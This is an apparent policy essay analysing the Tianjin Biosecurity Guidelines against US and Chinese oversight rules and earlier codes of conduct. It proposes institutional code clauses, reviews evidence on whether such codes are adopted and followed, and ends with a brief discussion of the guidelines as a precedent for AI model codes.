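| Is the work of concern? | The project leader checks it against seven outcomes, such as greater transmissibility or a changed host range, and confirms the result in writing | Whether the work could have "significant negative societal consequences" |
| May it start? | No federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research; a federal review body examines borderline projects first | How to weigh a possible contribution to vaccines or treatments |
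| On what conditions? | A risk mitigation plan, which an institutional committee reviews at least once a year | Which safeguards are enough |
| When must it stop? | At once if it may meet the definition, with notice to the funder within 24 hours | Whether an unexpected result comes close enough |
| What may the authors publish? | Authors describe their precautions if the journal asks; journals should consider special review procedures | Almost everything |
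| Who decides? | The institution certifies the application, the review body makes a recommendation and the funding agency decides | What happens if the project leader and the committee disagree |

Institutions that break the rules can lose current federal funding and become ineligible for new life sciences funding for up to five years. Under this policy, the H5N1 experiments would probably not have received US funding, because they concerned both transmissibility and host range, and the question of whether to publish them might never have arisen. If it did, perhaps because someone else had paid for the work, editors would have little guidance beyond principle 7.

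Purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, is outside the ban unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. The guidelines are broader, because someone doing such work is probably a "scientist" under their footnote. The policy also bars federal funding for life sciences research in countries of concern. Huxiu names China among them, so an American group that wants to follow principle 10 by running experiments with colleagues in China could not use federal money for them.

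In late 2026 much of this system was still missing. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps flagged projects on hold until NIH issues its own requirements. The policy gave agencies 120 days, until 17 November, to publish guidance. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes with entries up to 16 November, included no such guidance. A scientist with a paused project knew what the government would not fund but had no NIH procedure for having it reviewed.

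NIH's draft biosafety policy of August 2026 will not fill this gap. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* describes the draft as a separate initiative, which would replace NIH's guidelines on recombinant and synthetic DNA and RNA. The draft covers laboratory research that may endanger human health and that involves human pathogens, toxins, or genetically modified cells, viruses or organisms other than plants. It would also apply to work that NIH does not fund, if the institution receives any NIH money. A comparison table from NIH (2026) confirms that the draft omits modified plants and plant pathogens that do not cause human disease. As worded, the draft would also exclude the vaccine group's cattle virus if it posed no risk to people, even if it could badly damage farming. The July policy does count harm to agriculture. NIH was still considering the draft in mid-November.

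China's binding Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, classes biotechnology research as high, medium or low risk according to the harm it could do to public health, industry, agriculture and the environment. Only organisations legally established in China may carry out high-risk and medium-risk work, and they must obtain approval or register it. Researchers must judge the risk class of their work and watch for changes, which makes part of principle 5 a legal duty.

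China's trial measures on science and technology ethics review, in force since December 2023, require institutions whose research involves sensitive ethical questions to have a review committee of at least seven members. For a short list of activities, including the synthesis of new species with a major impact on health or the environment, outside experts must review the committee's decision. The measures cover research ethics in general, so a committee could follow them and still overlook a weapons risk. But they specify who reviews the work, which the guidelines leave open.

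### General principles or specific rules

Frequent changes in American policy show one advantage of keeping the guidelines general. The United States issued oversight policies in 2012, 2014, 2017, 2024 and 2026, and an international text tied to any of them would soon have needed rewriting. A text for many countries also has to fit legal systems that assign these decisions differently. A firm rule on publication could have reduced support for the guidelines, since the German and Dutch codes already differ so much.

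Scientists disagree about how specific a code should be. When the Swiss Academy of Sciences discussed a possible code with 46 people, mostly life scientists, a majority doubted that it would be useful, and many disliked the restrictive tone of existing codes. Some wanted a statement of values. Others wanted more concrete rules, but accepted that individual institutions would probably have to write them, since one code could hardly do so for every life scientist. The guidelines take a similar approach, setting out general principles and leaving detailed rules to institutions.

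The objection is that principle 7 calls for a "balance" but gives no test for it, so it can justify either choice. The NSABB's 12 to 6 vote shows how far experts can differ after reading the same manuscript. A scientist who publishes every detail and one who withholds the entire paper can both claim to have followed the principle. An outsider can check only whether they weighed the risks at all, which is a serious weakness when judging a scientist's conduct.

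More specific wording does not remove the problem, however. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, presents the July policy as a "single, clear standard". Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, told reporters that the policy could prove too loose or too strict, according to Huxiu. Gigi Gronvall, who had argued for the BWC to endorse the guidelines, said the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology also objected to the policy's broad categories. Even the ban involves a balance, because a footnote to the definition says that possible benefits for medical countermeasures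 "should be weighed" against the harm, but gives no method for doing so.

Still, the guidelines could have been more specific without quickly becoming outdated. Lists of agents change often, but lists of worrying outcomes have changed little. Six of the seven classes in the 2004 Fink report reappear, in slightly different words, in the 2026 US policy. Procedures are even easier to write down, because countries can agree that someone must decide which experiments are too dangerous without agreeing on which ones are. Chinese, Swiss and American law would all be compatible with a rule that every institution must name, before work begins, a person with the power to halt it.

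## Writing a code from the guidelines and getting it used

An institution that wants a rule on halting experiments, or on anything else the guidelines leave open, has to write it into its own code. It can borrow from the three earlier texts behind the guidelines (China and Pakistan's draft code, the Hague Ethical Guidelines and the 2005 academies' statement), each of which contains duties that the guidelines omit.

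### What the drafters took from earlier texts

The principles take their order from the draft code in China and Pakistan's *Proposal for the development of a model code of conduct* (2016), which has nine headings, beginning with an "ethical benchmark" and ending with international exchanges. The guidelines keep all nine, mostly under new names, and add only principle 6, on education and training. Even that addition predates 2021. The 2018 version of the draft, which Dando and colleagues reprint, already encouraged biologists to talk with social scientists, philosophers and anthropologists. Principle 6 changed these to experts from the "social and human sciences".

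The tone changed more than the order between the 2016 draft code and the guidelines. The draft says that bio-scientists "shall follow" the code, whereas the guidelines use "should". The headings "Legal restraint" and "Constraint on the spread of research outcome" became "Laws and norms" and "Research findings dissemination". The guidelines also omit some of the draft's content, including the privacy and informed consent of human subjects. A hospital adapting principle 4 should put both back, even if national law already requires them.

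Much of the phrasing in the Tianjin Guidelines comes from chemistry. OPCW's *The Hague Ethical Guidelines* sets out nine "key elements" for chemists' codes, and the Tianjin Guidelines reuse several of its phrases, with biology in place of chemicals.

| Hague Ethical Guidelines (2015) | Tianjin guidelines (2021) |
|---|---|
| "aware of the multiple uses of chemicals" | "aware of the multiple applications of biological sciences" (principle 3) |
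| "apply the highest ethical standards" | "apply the highest ethical standards" (principle 4) |
| "a strong culture of safety, health, and security" | "a culture of safety and security" (principle 5) |
| prevent misuse of "scientific knowledge, tools and technologies" | prevent misuse of "biological knowledge, tools and technologies" (principle 8) |
| equipment and facilities not used for "illegal, harmful or destructive purposes" | equipment and facilities not used for "illegal, harmful or malicious purposes" (principle 9) |

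The more important change in the last row is in who holds the responsibility. The Hague text gives it to individual chemistry practitioners, while principle 9 gives it to institutions, so a university that copies principle 9 unchanged places no such duty on its own staff. The change from "destructive" to "malicious" makes little difference, since "harmful" covers most of what either word would add.

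The 2005 academies' statement had a less visible influence on the guidelines. Its idea that scientists have a "special responsibility" recurs in principle 1, and its expectation that they know and teach the relevant laws recurs in principles 2 and 6.

### Duties the drafters left out

The drafters don't explain in their slides and articles what they left out of the guidelines or why. A single institution doesn't need many countries to agree on its code, so the code can be stricter than the guidelines.

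**Reporting misuse.** Under the Hague text, chemists should report "any misuse" of chemicals, knowledge, equipment and facilities to the relevant authorities. IAP (2005) set a much higher threshold, under which scientists should raise concerns about activities that violate the BWC or international customary law. The argument for a reporting duty is that colleagues may be the only people able to notice that something is wrong. But they can be mistaken, and a false accusation of weapons work could end a career. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* counts the Dutch academy's duty to report suspicions among the more contested rules in existing codes.

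The duty is still worth restoring, with a threshold somewhere between a treaty violation and "any misuse" of equipment. A technician can rarely tell whether a colleague is violating the treaty, because that depends on the colleague's purpose. "Any misuse" could include personal use of a department van.

**Theft and diversion.** Chemists should also protect chemicals, equipment and facilities against theft and diversion. The Tianjin guidelines mention neither, which is odd because preventing them is a large part of biosecurity. There is little objection to restoring this duty beyond the cost of locks and record-keeping, but the wording needs to suit biology. A chemist can weigh a bottle to see whether any is missing, but such checks are less useful in biology, where a thief can grow more culture from a single drop or copy a data file and leave the original in place. A biological code should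 therefore concentrate on who has access and on records of who used it.

The Hague text makes supervisors responsible for ensuring that the people they supervise do not use chemicals, equipment and facilities for harm. A group leader sees far more of a student's work than the university does, so the duty belongs partly with the leader. But the word "ensure" could make a leader answerable for something a student did secretly. Under the milder 2005 statement, supervisors should promote adherence to its principles and act as role models. A workable compromise is to require "reasonable steps" and list them: an induction, a regular talk about risks, and a check on who holds keys and passwords.

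**Refusing harmful research.** The 2005 duty to refuse research with only harmful consequences would rarely apply, but it could protect junior staff, who could cite it if a supervisor gave them such work. Some readers might take it as permission for all other research, though. A more useful version would let anyone decline a task they believe carries a serious risk of misuse, without penalty, until someone outside the project has reviewed it. People could abuse this to delay work they dislike, so the review should be quick.

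**An independent committee.** The 2016 draft code called for each organisation to have an independent risk review committee of scholars from relevant fields. Independence matters because a project's leader is likely to judge it favourably. But a small institute may not have enough experts who are neither collaborators nor rivals, and may have to share a committee with a neighbouring university. Committee members also need training. Participants in the Swiss discussions of a possible code thought that biosafety officers and institute managers, as well as researchers, had little awareness of misuse. The 2016 text doesn't specify whether the committee can stop a project, so an institution that restores this provision should do so.

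The most contentious omission is the 2016 draft code's call to "restrain or stop" the spread of findings that non-state actors might abuse or that threaten public health. The English text is an unofficial translation. The Chinese verbs mean "restrict or prohibit", but the phrase translated as "censorship mechanism" in the paragraph on organisations means only a review system.

Even in a better translation, the test is far too broad, because someone might misuse almost any paper on a pathogen. It is also too narrow, because it mentions non-state actors but not governments. The Swiss scientists thought it highly unlikely that terrorists would turn to cutting-edge biotechnology, but some worried about secret state programmes.

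The argument for some power of this kind is that nobody can recall a preprint once it is online. An institution could let its committee delay release for a fixed period, say 30 days, if it gives written reasons. Withholding details permanently is harder, because someone would have to decide who may see them. That problem prevented redaction of the H5N1 papers.

### A sample clause on reporting

A university could combine the reporting duty with protection against theft in a clause like this:

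> Staff and students must tell the biosecurity officer by the end of the next working day if (a) they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has stolen, diverted or misused biological materials, data or equipment, or (b) their work produces an unexpected result that others could use to cause serious harm. If the concern involves the officer, staff and students must tell the head of research instead. Whoever receives the report must record it, reply in writing within five working days and notify the authorities where the law requires it. Anyone may also go directly to the authorities. The university will not penalise anyone for a report made in good faith, even if it proves mistaken.

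Part (b) exists because dangerous results usually involve no wrongdoing. The student in the cattle vaccine group who notices that a strain spreads more easily could report it without accusing anyone. "Reasonable grounds" is meant to exclude gossip, and the written reply makes it harder for the officer to ignore a report.

The clause uses "must", so it belongs in employment contracts and student regulations, where the university can enforce it. A lawyer should check it against national rules on whistleblowing, data protection and defamation. The deadlines are guesses, so an institution should change any that don't suit its work.

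### How far the guidelines are used

The guidelines have spread mostly through talks, endorsements and teaching materials. According to Gronvall and colleagues, the International Union of Biochemistry and Molecular Biology sent them to its members. The drafters also made them available in six languages. A group within the Global Health Security Agenda, an international partnership on infectious disease threats, supported them in the Agenda's *Statement on Importance of Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024).

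The most substantial teaching project outside China came from the Global Young Academy, an organisation of 200 early- and mid-career researchers. The academy's *Biosecurity workshop at GYA Annual General Meeting to unveil interactive video series* (2024) announced interactive videos and a social media toolkit on the guidelines, to be launched in Washington that May. IAP paid for the project, and the partners included African, Caribbean and Islamic-world academies and the national academies of Argentina, Pakistan and the United States. The announcement describes the materials but gives no evidence of how many people have used them.

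Tianjin University bases teaching on the guidelines. Xue also lists international training, including workshops in Wuhan that drew 124 scientists and laboratory managers from 48 countries. Those workshops began in 2018, three years before the guidelines existed, so not all of them should count as use of the guidelines.

There is no well-documented case of a university, company or country writing the guidelines into its binding rules. The drafters describe none in their own accounts, though they had every reason to. Some institution may have done so without publicity, which is hard to rule out because no central record exists.

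Earlier codes spread slowly too. Dando and colleagues report that codes derived from the Dutch biosecurity code and the 2005 statement were never widely used, despite the statement's many endorsements. They attribute this to the enormous effort needed to engage life scientists. The national codes that did follow were often written with foreign help. *Building and implementing a multi-level system of ethical code for biologists* (Xue, Shang and Zhang, 2021) cites Indonesia's 2015 code, written with help from the Dutch academy, and Tunisia's 2019 code, written with help from the German government.

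### The survey of biosecurity teaching

In early 2022, a team at London Metropolitan University surveyed people who had run biosecurity education projects to find out what resources existed for putting the guidelines into practice. Shang and Dando estimate in *Biosecurity Education in Support of the Tianjin Guidelines* that there had been at most about 100 such projects since the turn of the century. The team hoped for 25 replies to its 21-question online questionnaire and received 26.

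The organisers were mostly academic life scientists in a wide range of countries, and their projects focused mainly on raising awareness and teaching. They commonly used lectures and seminars, and less often interactive online courses and on-the-job training. The materials were usually in English, and very few projects translated them even into the other official UN languages. According to London Metropolitan University, few people from information technology or engineering took part. The team recommended using cartoons, manga and films to reach more scientists and, in the longer term, creating a dedicated international network like the one for nuclear security education.

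These findings are useful for planning but not for much more. The sample was not random, some respondents skipped questions, and the team knew of projects in Ukraine, the Middle East and North Africa, and West Africa that it had failed to reach. Most of the period surveyed also came before the guidelines, so the survey measures the teaching capacity institutions can draw on and provides almost no evidence of whether anyone has adopted the guidelines.

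### What happened to the Hague guidelines

Supporters of the Tianjin guidelines often point to the chemists' Hague guidelines, which supplied material for the Global Chemists' Code of Ethics within a year. OPCW (2016) slightly overstates their role in saying that they "inspired the creation" of this code. According to Brown (2019), in *Global Chemists' Code of Ethics*, the American Chemical Society and a US national laboratory had proposed the project in 2014, before anyone wrote the Hague text. Participants drafted the code in April 2016 at a workshop in Kuala Lumpur, which the society organised and the US State Department funded.

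The society then promoted the code through workshops in Morocco, Kenya and Australia in 2017, and required each participant to reach 100 people at home. By 2019 more than 8,000 people had attended follow-up events, and the code had been translated into seven languages. The Libyan Chemical Society set up a chemical security division after a further meeting in 2018. Biologists could copy this method at modest cost. But attendance figures measure only how many people heard about the code, and of these results the Libyan division comes closest to a change in how anyone works.

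The American Chemical Society's *Global Chemists' Code of Ethics* also leaves out some of the Hague duties. It has a section on security but no duty to report misuse. Its only specific duty for supervisors is to keep their scientific writings free of "defects and errors", which has little to do with weapons. An institution that wants the stricter duties should take them from the Hague text.

### Whether codes change behaviour

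Xue and colleagues, who support the guidelines and include one of their drafters, write that there is "little empirical evidence" linking life science codes to better behaviour. They also cite a concern, raised by critics of the Dutch code of conduct for scientists, that codes could reduce moral awareness to compliance. Hardly anyone has measured the effects of codes, so neither point shows that they fail.

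A code can fail because the people it is meant for don't know about it. *Navigating biosafety concerns within COVID-19 do-it-yourself (DIY) science* examines Just One Giant Lab, an online community whose biosafety board wrote guidelines for COVID-19 projects. The guidelines seem to have helped the organisers exclude some proposals. But in interviews, board members and leaders doubted that participants knew the guidelines existed, and one of them had trouble finding the guidelines. Nobody had checked whether projects complied. These were biosafety rules in an unusually loose organisation, but a university's code can just as easily sit unread on a web page.

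There is more agreement about how to get a code noticed. Chemists at the workshop that produced the Hague text concluded that those who intend to use a code must draft their own text and champion its values (OPCW, *Report of the Second Workshop on Ethical Guidelines*, 2015). The Royal Society, the UK's national academy of science, argues that writing a code itself raises awareness and starts discussion. This is a good reason to include students and technicians in the drafting, and to accept that it will take longer. NSABB's *Codes of Conduct Tool Kit* gives practical steps, starting with deciding whether an institution needs a code and whether writing one is feasible.

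An analysis presented at the OPCW workshop compared 142 codes relevant to chemistry. Their wording varied mainly with the type of organisation that wrote them, and less with its region. A university looking for a model would probably do better with a foreign university's code than with a local manufacturer's.

After adoption, the easiest step is to add the code to training that people already have to attend. *The Need for Biosecurity Education in Biotechnology Curricula* recommends this for the ethics courses that NIH requires. It also proposes adding biosafety sections to grant applications to reach established researchers. Some of the Swiss scientists wanted funders to go further and pay extra for projects that include a review of their own biosecurity.

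An institution can also collect some of the missing evidence itself. Before introducing the code, it could give staff and students a short case and ask what they would do and whom they would tell, then repeat the exercise a year later. It could count reports under the new clause and check how many risk assessments researchers updated after their grants began. A rise in reports could mean either more problems or more willingness to mention them. Comparing departments that adopt the code at different times would help a little. None of this would prove that the code prevented a weapon, because such cases are too rare for any one university to measure.

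### A precedent for codes on AI models

In December 2025, a group of experts proposed the guidelines as an example for AI, a field the drafters had not addressed. INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) came out of a dialogue on military AI between American, Chinese and other experts. INHR, which has offices in Geneva and the United States, runs the dialogue with the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank. The fourth of the paper's 20 recommendations is that governments involve AI and biotechnology companies in planning national measures, including codes of conduct, for highly capable general-purpose models and for biological models with dangerous capabilities. A footnote calls the guidelines "a useful example and precedent" for preventing misuse without hindering beneficial research.

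Fourteen organisations endorsed the recommendations, but not all of them were independent, since they include the Tianjin University and Johns Hopkins centres that helped to write the guidelines. CNAS experts took part in the drafting, but CNAS has a policy of not making endorsements.

The guidelines are a better precedent for how to write such a code than for what to put in it. They show that Chinese and American institutions can agree on a text about misuse, which is useful when governments find it difficult to do so. But the fourth recommendation also calls for safety evaluations before release and for thresholds based on what a model can do, and the guidelines contain neither. INHR also says governments should require the most important evaluations and consider mandates where competition keeps companies from adopting good practice voluntarily.

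The glossary is the most immediately useful part for a laboratory that trains its own biological models. It extends biosecurity to protecting model weights (the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves) and AI tools that could materially assist misuse. Principle 3 already covers "data", but a code should name the weights separately and make someone responsible for them, because anyone who copies them can run the model elsewhere.
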